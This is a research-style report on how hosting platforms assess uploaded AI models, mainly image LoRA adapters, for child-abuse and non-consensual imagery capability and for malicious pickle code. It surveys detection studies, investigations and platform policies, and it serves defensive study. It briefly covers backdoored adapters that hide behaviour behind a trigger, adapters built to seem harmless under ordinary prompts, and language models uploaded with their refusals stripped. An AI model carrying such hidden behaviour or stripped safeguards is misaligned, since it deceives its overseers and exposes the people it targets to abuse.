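# Assessing third-party AI models on hosting platforms at the speed they are uploaded

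## Uploaded models, adapters and the ways to assess them

A hosting platform is a service where people upload AI models that others can download or run. Hugging Face hosts all kinds of models, including language models, while Civitai concentrates on image generators. Most models on these sites are third-party models, meaning someone other than the platform made them. The maker might be a research group releasing the model behind a paper, or a hobbyist who trained an image generator to draw in the style of old railway posters.

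An uploaded model may generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM, or AIG-CSAM where an AI system produced it) or sexual images of a real person who never agreed to them, which are one form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The file may also contain malicious code. Platforms have rules against such uploads, but to enforce them they need to know what each upload does, and new ones arrive by the thousand. The obvious test for CSAM, generating some images and looking at them, is also generally a crime.

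### Assessing a stranger's model

Model-hosting platforms are designed to make uploading easy. Hugging Face's documentation page *The Model Hub* gives the hub's purposes as storing, discovering and sharing models, and visitors can also run many of them through connected services. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) lists Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub as platforms where any user can upload freely. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that uploaded models are awkward to moderate because a model contains content, as a video does, but is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can't review everything an image generator might produce, as they could with a video.

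A company testing its own image generator before release has the same problem, but is in a much better position to deal with it. It chose the training data, has only one model to examine, and can pay a team to spend weeks on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model produce prohibited output. If the team finds something, the company can retrain the model or delay the release. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), most developers today prompt the model and infer from its outputs whether it has a harmful capability. In this report, "prompt-and-output testing" means this method.

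A platform has almost none of those advantages. It usually never sees the training data, and the person who did see it may have a reason to lie. The platform can't repair a bad model, only refuse it, restrict it or take it down. Its work grows with every upload, because each new model needs its own prompts and review.

Once someone has downloaded a model, the platform has no further control over that copy. Built-in safety filters are then little help because they are often optional add-ons that a user can switch off, as Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *What Lurks Within*. This has led to interest in pre-distribution screening, which means checking a model after upload and before others can obtain it. The industry's detection of harmful models is still primarily reactive, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine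 Learning (ICML). They write that companies remove models that someone has flagged, rather than evaluating them before giving access, and that red teaming is less common on third-party platforms than among developers.

### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

Few uploaders train a model from scratch. Most specialise a base model, which is a general model, such as Stable Diffusion, that somebody else trained at great expense. The direct way to do this is full fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples and lets all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) change. The resulting file is as large as the original.

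Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, where a separate full copy of a 175-billion-parameter model for every task was prohibitively expensive. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. Take one weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. The specialised model uses instead

W′ = W + BA

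where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than either d or k. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank of 32, B and A together hold 64,000 numbers, against a million in W. What this gives up is flexibility, because the correction can only push the layer's output in r independent directions. For teaching a model one character or one style, that is usually plenty.

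The saving in size is larger still across a whole model, because an adapter need not change every layer. Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 25 MB, compared with about 5 GB for the full model, a factor of 200.

The small file does nothing alone, however. A user has to load it with a base model, and can load other adapters at the same time or merge several into one. The file the platform receives is therefore different from the combined model that generates images on a user's computer, which makes it hard to say what an adapter "can do".

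Most of the image generators at issue are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through repeated denoising steps. In training, software blends a picture x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 (almost all picture) towards 0 (almost all noise) as the step number t rises. The network learns to predict the noise in the blend. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a list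 of vectors, roughly one per word. For each position in the unfinished picture, a cross-attention layer then computes how much weight to give each vector and mixes in their information accordingly. Every layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, at every step. An auditor can record these and stop before running the decoder, so no picture is ever produced.

### Three questions about one file

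Suppose someone trains an adapter on a couple of hundred drawings of a cartoon dog and uploads it. Yuan and colleagues built similar adapters for ten cartoon characters as test cases. A platform might want to know whether the file is safe to open, what the model was trained for, or what it can produce. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers differ even for this adapter.

Whether the file is safe to open is an ordinary computer security question. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that loading one can run arbitrary code on the user's machine. Safetensors, a newer and simpler format for weights, avoids this problem. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time a user commits a change. These scans don't check what a model generates, so our dog adapter could fail one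 even if it draws only dogs, and an adapter trained on abuse imagery could pass because its weights are just numbers and contain no virus.

The adapter here was trained for the dog, which is a fact about its history. Suriyakumar and colleagues also define their target by an adapter's history. They call it direct harmful specialisation, and it depends on whether someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on data from a prohibited category. The answer is yes or no, regardless of what anyone later does with the file.

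The adapter can produce far more than its training pictures show. It can draw the dog on the moon, though no training picture had a moon in it, because the base model could already draw moons. Loaded with its base model, it can also draw most of what the base model could draw before. If that includes nude adults, a platform that removed every upload capable of producing sexual images would have to remove the cartoon-dog adapter too.

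Models can also combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on faces with blonde hair and no glasses, and on faces with glasses and other hair colours. The models could then generate blondes wearing glasses, although the training data contained none. The child-safety worry is that a model could combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content in the same way. How often the combination appeared depended on the sampling method. With 750 training images of people in glasses, ordinary sampling produced blondes in glasses about 0.1% of the time. In a companion test with black hair, a different sampling method produced the combination more than 25% of the time, from only 250 such images. The comparison isn't clean because the hair colours differ, but it illustrates the researchers' distinction between propensity, what a model tends to produce,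 and capability, what it can produce under some input. A tester who sees no such images under ordinary sampling has learned only about the model's propensity.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that "capability is not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation". It depends on how people will use the adapter. Whether a capability counts as harmful depends on the platform's policy; a site might allow some adult content but nothing involving minors. Their decision to look for harmful specialisation instead seems right for a screen that has only the upload to go on. They acknowledge, however, that an adapter with a clean history can still contribute to harm when a user merges it with another, which a screen for specialisation is not designed to catch.

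### Where the evidence can come from

The easiest evidence to obtain is the uploader's description, which includes the title, the tags, the "model card" that explains what the model is for, and whatever the training software wrote into the file. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the information written by training software varies a great deal. One popular program records the learning rate, details of the image set and how often each caption word occurred. Another records little beyond the base model, a step count and a single trigger word (a word that calls up the trained subject). The uploader controls all of this information, so it can fully answer the question about the dog adapter's training, but only if the uploader is honest.

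Outputs are harder to fake because they come from the model itself, but assessing them takes two steps. Someone has to find a prompt that brings out the subject, and then a person or a classifier has to recognise the subject in the image. Yuan and colleagues argue that both steps often fail for community models, because uploaders leave trigger words out of the description and classifiers trained on photographs do badly on synthetic images. An image of the subject therefore shows that the model can generate it, but failing to get one after fifty prompts is only weak evidence that it can't.

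The remaining option is to examine the model itself, which an auditor can do in two ways. The first is to analyse the weights without running the model. Africa and colleagues do this for image adapters, and *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) does it for adapters whose makers have hidden a behaviour behind a trigger. The second is to run the model and record its activations without decoding an image, as Suriyakumar and colleagues do. Neither approach depends on the uploader's honesty or on finding a prompt that happens to expose the behaviour. The drawback is that a person can't tell from a list of activations what the model would depict, so the auditor needs a classifier trained on examples, and its verdict is a statistical guess.

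### Counting a screen's mistakes

Since the verdicts are guesses, it matters how often they miss harmful uploads and how often they flag harmless ones. For example, a screen might examine 100 adapters, 10 of them harmful, and flag 17, of which 8 are harmful and 9 are harmless.

Recall is the share of harmful models that the screen flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are harmful, 8 out of 17, or about 47%. The screen therefore catches most harmful adapters and clears 90% of harmless ones, but more than half of the adapters it flags are harmless.

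Any one of these figures can look good even when the test is poor. Yuan and colleagues tried several prompt-and-output tests on adapters trained to depict celebrities. One had a precision of 100% but a recall of only 6%, since it was always right when it flagged something but rarely did so. Another had a recall of 98% but a precision of 51%, because it flagged nearly everything.

Most detectors give each model a score, and the operator chooses the score above which to flag. Lowering this threshold raises both recall and the number of false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. If two harmful adapters score 0.9 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful adapter scores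 higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. For three or more classes, researchers often compute the AUROC for each class against all the others and take the average. A high AUROC isn't enough to establish that a detector suits a platform, because it doesn't measure the number of false alarms at the threshold the platform would use.

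### The open problem

Kale and colleagues list "Automated model assessment" among 15 open problems in child safety. They ask, "How can models be assessed for AIG-CSAM capabilities and CSAM training data automatically?" They want a method that scales because third-party models are a large part of what people use and do not always get a CSAM assessment before deployment, and a platform can't enforce a policy on models it hasn't assessed.

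They found the existing tools inadequate. Researchers can sometimes extract training images from a diffusion model, which would show what it was trained on, but current techniques work by prompting for the material, and prompting for CSAM breaks US law. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network do what, might allow an auditor to search the weights directly for a capability. Nobody had tried it for CSAM, and researchers who look for abusive models to test it on may put themselves at risk. Assessment of text-to-video models was "broadly unexplored". Their recommended research directions include image-free auditing, which would detect a harmful model before it generates any images.

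Suriyakumar and colleagues (April 2026) and Africa and colleagues (July 2026), both discussed above, have since taken up that suggestion for LoRA adapters. Both studies address the narrower question of what an adapter was trained on, and Africa and colleagues still describe automated, image-free assessment of adapters for harmful capability as an open problem.

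## What surveys and investigations of hosting platforms found

### How many models there are

Hugging Face hosted more than three million models in early September 2026, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026). That is consistent with the July total of over 2.9 million in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The two sources differ more on datasets and applications. Euronews reports 500,000 datasets and a million applications, while *Unmoderated by Design* reports nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million applications.

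Neither source gives an upload rate, but older totals allow a rough estimate. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) reports 700,072 repositories on 15 June 2024, where a repository is the folder of files behind one entry on the site. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at around 2.1 million in January 2026. The site gained about 1.4 million models in those 19 months, or some 2,400 a day. Between January and July 2026 it gained another 800,000, or between 3,800 and 5,300 a day depending on the exact dates of the two counts, so the pace has roughly doubled.

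This is net growth. Uploaders and the platform delete models, so the number of new uploads must be higher. A maker can also replace the files in an existing repository at any time, which would call for a fresh check. But not every repository contains a working model. Chakraborti and colleagues excluded repositories that had restricted access or that nobody could readily deploy, which left 456,545, about 65% of the total.

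Public data on the number of models on Civitai is much poorer. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) reports that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. That count is a minimum for one category of model at one moment, and it doesn't measure Civitai's current total or its daily uploads.

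### What uploaders write about their models

A platform that receives thousands of models a day would save a great deal of work if it could rely on uploaders' documentation. In its model card template, Hugging Face asks makers to describe, among other things, how they evaluated the model and what its risks, biases and limitations are. Chakraborti and colleagues found that, of 456,545 usable projects, about 15.9% (roughly 73,000) had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% (roughly 10,000) had documentation of risks.

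Even the 15.9% probably overstates how many makers had looked for harmful uses. Evaluation usually means measuring a model's accuracy on data held back from training, and a maker can report excellent accuracy at labelling photographs of birds without having asked how anyone might abuse the model. An empty section is also weak evidence of neglect, since a maker may test a model carefully and never write it up. Still, a platform can't expect to learn about risks from the model card, because about 98 cards in 100 have nothing on the subject.

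The researchers then examined which makers document risks, using 7,902 open-source models with fuller information. Makers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks, even when the researchers controlled for other features of the projects. Competition to build better models does not seem to improve the documentation. Among 789 projects on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the higher-scoring models were less likely to come with an account of their risks, perhaps because admitting a model's faults does nothing to raise its place in a ranking by accuracy. All these data date from June 2024, when the site was about a quarter of its present size, so today's percentages may differ.

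In a newer and more specific survey of image adapters, Africa and colleagues collected the titles, descriptions and tags of 63,288 adapters from one large platform, together with the headers that training software writes into the files. About 21% had the detailed header that one popular training program produces, and another 45% had only the sparse header that its rival produces. The remaining third were a mixture. Two very similar adapters can come with very different amounts of information, and the difference has little to do with how forthcoming their makers were.

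The researchers searched 13,224 of the detailed headers for a combination of training settings that would suit an adapter built to appear harmless under ordinary prompts, and found it in only 22, or 0.2%. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a fifth of the sample, and someone who takes care to hide an adapter's subject has no reason to leave the evidence in the header.

The survey also shows what kinds of adapters a screen would have to handle. Among adapters with a known base model, 68.7% modified FLUX, a newer family of image generators, and 18.5% modified SDXL, a larger relative of the original Stable Diffusion. Only 4.0% modified Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that is popular with researchers and that Africa and colleagues used for their own main benchmark. A detector that worked only on that model would miss 96% of these adapters. By the survey's classification,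 about a fifth of adapters leave the attention layers unchanged, so a method that examined only those layers would find nothing to analyze in them.

Africa and colleagues conclude that metadata alone isn't enough for moderation. Their numbers support this, though they measure how much information the adapters carry, not how much of it is false. The researchers didn't compare the descriptions with what the adapters generate, so the survey doesn't estimate how many uploaders lie. It also doesn't estimate how many of the 63,288 adapters are harmful.

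### Counting models of real people

Some uploaders state openly what their models are for, and investigators can count those models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, meaning image models specialised to depict an identifiable person. They searched the metadata of publicly downloadable models, including names, descriptions and tags. They found almost 35,000 deepfake models and a very large rise in their availability.

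According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the models targeted women, and many appeared to be intended for generating NCII, even though the platforms' terms of service forbid it. Much of the growth in such models is due to LoRA, which lets people make them quickly on an ordinary consumer computer.

This design is good at showing which models are available. If a model's page has an actress's name in the title and sexual terms among the tags, an investigator can tell roughly what the model offers without generating anything, and can repeat the check across thousands of pages. The design can't show what people did with the models after downloading them. A model of a politician might be used for satire, and its page may look much the same as the page of a model used for abuse. The method also finds only models whose makers describe them, so the two sites presumably hosted more than 35,000 deepfake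 models. How many more depends on how many makers had a reason not to describe their models, and a great many makers gained such a reason in May 2025.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

That month Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. It gave the original uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and after the announcement they downloaded the models in large numbers and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them there. Hundreds of people belonged to the chat group coordinating the work, and they were still finding and copying models.

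The uploaders gave the copies generic names, so neither looking at the page nor searching for a celebrity would reveal the subject. The reporter could identify the copies only because other people had kept records. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a spreadsheet of the models that Civitai had deleted, listing each one's name, old address and hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so that identical files have identical hashes). The archivists' own index connected the old entries to the new copies, so the reporter could use the two records together to follow a model from one platform to the other.

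The 5,000 copies amount to about one in ten of the 50,000 or more models that Civitai deleted, and the copying was still going on at the time. The investigation is good evidence that models move between platforms, and that a ban on one site can leave another with more to moderate. It also exposes a weakness in counting by metadata, which would have overstated the fall in supply that summer. If Hawkins and colleagues had repeated their search then, they would have seen thousands of deepfake models disappear from Civitai and few appear on Hugging Face, because the copies no longer carried the words they were searching for.

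The reporter didn't have to test any models because the files had a known history, and a platform with the same spreadsheet could have automatically checked its own files against the hashes. This check recognises only exact copies of models that someone has already identified, so it wouldn't catch new ones. But the problem here seems to have been entirely one of copies, so the two platforms needed a shared list more than a sophisticated detector.

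Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's requests for comment. The models may not have broken its rules. Its content policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids a model of a real person, which produces sexual images only if a user asks for them. The vast majority of the 5,000 models depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media's earlier reporting had shown people using models of this kind to make non-consensual pornography. 404 Media didn't measure how often people downloaded the copies from Hugging Face, or what they made with them.

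Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a follow-up from the same month, described models of teenage celebrities on the site. Hugging Face removed some of the models, but not all, after Transformer sent it their addresses. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that the company has since changed its terms to limit the misuse of hosted models, after warnings about content involving young Australians.

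### What people ask image editors to do

Both of these investigations concern models that people download and run on their own computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin looked instead at Hugging Face's Spaces, the applications counted in its July total, which let anyone run a model in a web browser without installing it. An image-editing Space takes a picture and a written instruction and returns an altered picture. Users build most Spaces, but many run on Hugging Face's computers, so the platform has much more control over them than over a downloaded file.

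On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, to find out how many had safeguards. They kept the Spaces that output images or video and used a language model to search each one's source code for checks on user input or on the output. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 15 of them (3%) showed evidence of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. The safeguards were typically the standard Stable Diffusion filter, which blocks an image if it detects explicit content.

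A language model can misread code, and Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that some of its verdicts may be wrong. Still, the overall finding would change little unless it had missed dozens of filters. More seriously, the audit covered only code written by the Space's author. A Space with no visible safeguard could still be hard to misuse, because the model it runs may refuse certain requests or an outside service it relies on may have its own filters.

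The researchers identified the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person with a plain request to undress them, and did not try to get around refusals. The report describes prompting the underlying models, though some press accounts call this a test of nine Spaces. Seven of the nine models complied, and the other two might have complied with a different request. Nine top-ranked image editors are not a representative sample of everything on the site, so TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) is right that the results don't show every Hugging Face model to be unsafe.

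The rest of the investigation measured demand. The researchers had no record of real users' requests, so they created one by publishing image-editing Spaces that looked like ordinary tools and were not advertised for sexual content. Whenever someone submitted a picture and an instruction, the Space recorded the submission and returned an error message instead of generating an image. It logged no account names or network addresses. In one week the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. To avoid reviewing them all themselves, the researchers used a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) to sort them into categories, then checked a subset by hand.

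It classified 73% of the requests, about 790, as sexual. The rest were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53 in a week, the target was a minor, and a working tool that complied would have produced CSAM. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of all requests. Most targets appeared to be ordinary people, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures were themselves AI-generated. If that pattern is general, counts of celebrity models like those by Hawkins and colleagues and 404 Media miss most of the people at risk, because an image editor needs only one photograph of the victim and no specialised adapter.

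Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because Spaces marketed for sexual content would attract more of it. That is true of those Spaces, but the figure could be too high for image editors in general. Every visitor to the test Spaces got an error message. Someone who wanted a background removed could go to any of the popular tools, while someone who wanted a sexual image might reword the request and try again, and each new wording counted as another submission. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record who the users were, so it is unknown how many people made the 790 sexual requests. The share involving minors is the least certain figure because it rests on a few dozen cases, some of which depend on a software estimate of a person's age.

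Even a few dozen attempts to sexualise children in one week, on unadvertised tools that never worked, are evidence of real demand. The experiment can't show how much of the traffic on Hugging Face as a whole is of this kind, or how many images the working Spaces produce.

### Hugging Face's response to the Spaces findings

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July and incorporated some of the company's feedback. Press reports are the main source for the company's public position. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

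That last claim has some merit. Each Space is a separate program written however its maker likes, and some pass the work to another company's servers, so there may be no single point at which Hugging Face could intercept every prompt. But this is an argument only against intercepting prompts. A platform could require image-editing Spaces to include a filter, or test each one before listing it, without reading anybody's requests. A 5 August update on the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does the testing automatically. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face Spaces, found some that could generate NCII, and considers the approach technically feasible. The same approach would not work for CSAM.

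Politicians took up the findings within days. In the committee's letter, signed on 30 July, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space undergoes before the public can use it, how many Spaces it had identified as capable of generating NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried the filtering it described as impossible. She requested answers by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

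### Language models without safeguards

Language models raise a similar problem that is easier to count. Most large developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and other people modify the models to remove the refusals and upload the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as modified in this way in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. This count also depends on uploaders' own labels, but people who remove refusals often want others to find their models, which gives them a reason to label them. Makers of deepfake models had the same incentive until Civitai's ban.

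The tags don't show whether such a model should be allowed on the platform. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to generate malicious code, but a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for either. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that a determined criminal could remove the refusals at home, but that offering the result to everybody is very different. In early October, Hugging Face took down one model whose maker had explicitly marketed it for cyberattacks. Others with similar marketing stayed up, and the company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why.

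### The missing denominator

These numbers are a poor basis for estimating how many uploads are harmful, because the investigators sensibly looked where they expected to find problems. The 5,000 re-uploaded models would be well under 1% of Hugging Face's repositories, but they are only the copies that one reporter could trace with the help of a list. The 35,000 models in *Deepfakes on Demand* are only those whose makers described them. The AI Forensics percentages refer to requests and to popular Spaces, and a model that thousands of people misuse still counts as one upload.

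Investigators usually measure a share by drawing a random sample and examining every item in it. If they picked 2,000 adapters at random from the corpus that Africa and colleagues surveyed and found 10 harmful ones, the estimate would be 0.5%. But this requires a reliable way to tell whether an unlabelled adapter is harmful, which the platforms lack. An investigator could at least check for deepfakes of adults by generating pictures and looking at them, but doing the same for CSAM is generally illegal. None of these investigations counted CSAM models. The closest figure is the roughly 53 requests in the AI Forensics experiment, which measures what people wanted from an ordinary image editor, not how many uploaders have trained a model to produce CSAM.

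## What platforms say they check when a model is uploaded

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload, even though the site gains thousands of models a day. It can do this because it checks only for hostile code that could run when the file is opened and for passwords left in the file. Finding out what a model generates is much harder. By its own account, Civitai relies mostly on the model's web page, complaints from users and a list of files already known to be harmful.

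### File checks on Hugging Face

Suppose the maker of the cartoon-dog adapter saves it as a pickle file. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which can include importing a function and calling it. A harmless file imports a function that rebuilds arrays of numbers and passes it the weights, but a malicious one might import a function that runs system commands and pass it a command that steals passwords. Python carries out the instructions while it loads the file, so the attack happens before the user generates any pictures.

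Hugging Face runs each file through ClamAV, an antivirus program that recognises known malware. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file with an updated version of the program. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, the site also uses PickleScan, which inspects pickle files for dangerous code, and TruffleHog, which searches for passwords and access keys. This last search mainly protects uploaders who have published their own credentials by accident. Hugging Face also displays the functions that each pickle file would import. A file of weights has a good reason to import a function that rebuilds arrays, but not one that starts other programs.

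Outside companies also scan files on Hugging Face. JFrog's scanner looks for malicious uses of any code it finds in a file because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, code inside model weights is not always malicious. The security company Protect AI provides another scanner, Guardian. In October 2025, the malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear beside files on the site, so people could see them before downloading. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed pages on malware scanning, pickle scanning, secrets scanning, Protect AI and JFrog. All five cover security, not what a model generates.

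Scanning on this scale is feasible because nobody has to run the model. The software reads the file and looks for the same danger signs whatever the model is for, so it needs no prompts or human reviewer. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. If the work began with its Hugging Face partnership in October 2024, that is roughly 25,000 versions a day, about ten times the number of models Hugging Face was gaining each day.

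Protect AI found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the maker intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a security scanner, but it guarantees false alarms, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested Hugging Face's scanners with the company's permission. They uploaded files that exploited weaknesses they had found in two model-loading libraries, along with harmless files for comparison. Hugging Face labels each file with the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. It therefore flagged an exploit that only one scanner had recognised, but it also labelled two harmless files "Unsafe" because they contained a feature that can hold code.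 More worryingly, it gave the label "Safe" to two malicious files in a format that none of the scanners supported.

"Safe" therefore means only that no scanner flagged the model, and users may take it to mean more. In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with scanners.

A scanner that looks for known dangers will miss some new ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) instead describes an allowlist, which permits only imports that the developers consider safe. This can work for model files because loading a set of weights requires only a few kinds of operation. It's hard to imagine an equivalent for content, since nobody could list all the acceptable pictures an image generator might produce.

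Files are also available before their scans finish. A scan starts when the uploader commits a change and can take a few minutes, and the file has no badge until it finishes. If a scanner finds a problem, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove the file.

Many people use flagged models anyway. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as vulnerable in January 2026 and searched for their names in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one open-source project. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 82 Hugging Face Spaces. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers verified where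 a model came from or cleaned the file before loading it, though some developers may have read the warning and sensibly decided that the file was fine.

### Hubs that do not scan

Hugging Face is unusual in doing this much. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* compared it with four other hubs and found no documentation of automatic scanning by three of them, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub. At the fourth, OpenMMLab, maintainers review each contribution before accepting it. This is the most careful procedure of the five, but OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories in the study.

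Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub or Keras Hub either. Kaggle relies mainly on isolation, letting users run models in an online workspace separate from their own computers. This offers some protection against malicious code, but none to users who download the file and open it on their own computers. A platform could scan files without announcing it, so these comparisons cover only what the hubs tell their users.

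No hub in either study documents a thorough method of isolating the extra Python code that some models need. About 45,000 repositories across the five hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* contain such code, and a user who agrees to trust it gives a stranger's program free access to the machine.

### How the content rules arose

Platforms set rules about what models may generate only after they launched, and mostly in response to problems. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face had no content policy at first. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading, and let the company remove anything it found concerning.

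In the summer of 2022 a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He let it post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive suggested that the model could stay if the researcher added disclaimers and turned off the features that let visitors try it with a click. Staff eventually blocked all access and said they had been unable to find a licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research.

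That August the company published a content policy with rules for comments and discussions. It had no rules yet for models and datasets, and asked the public for feedback on those. A new version in June 2023 covered everything on the site and prohibited all sexual content involving minors, among many other things. When judging a model, staff would also consider where it came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

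Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". The company published a fuller set of rules in mid-2023, after users complained about problems that included models of girls who looked underage. Software then tagged every uploaded image, and if an uploader had marked a model as depicting a real person or a minor, a human moderator reviewed new images made with it. Gorwa and Veale noted that the human review relied on uploaders to label their own models, which someone making abusive material is unlikely to do.

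They also say that moderators can judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by its potential uses. Intended use is the easiest to check, since titles and descriptions often reveal it. Finding actual misuse requires monitoring how people use the model, and judging potential misuse requires understanding what the model can do. Civitai's later procedures deal mainly with intended use and reported misuse.

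### What Civitai examines

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes those procedures as of April 2025. The report, from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, covers eleven companies that agreed to a set of child-safety principles. Hugging Face is not among them. The companies supplied the information, and Thorn did not audit it.

Civitai's terms forbid uploading or using models to generate AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AIG-CSAM), sexually exploitative depictions of children, or photorealistic depictions of minors. Civitai enforces these terms with software that examines each model's metadata, tags, filenames and accompanying images for signs of minors. It uses both its own tools and tools from Hive, a content-moderation company. Finally, the system combines these results with the prompt, if there is one, because some models produce harmful images only in response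 to certain prompts.

Uploaders supply most of this evidence, so the review will probably catch those who openly describe an abusive adapter but may miss one with a bland name and innocent sample pictures.

Civitai also bans "nudifying" tools, which remove the clothes from pictures of people, and its moderators periodically search titles and descriptions for signs of them. By its own count, it had removed 19. Portnoff and Simpson say Civitai has yet to implement a consistent process for finding tools that nudify children. Invoke, an image-generation company in the same report, says it can't reliably tell a model built for nudifying from one that is merely capable of it unless the maker advertises that purpose.

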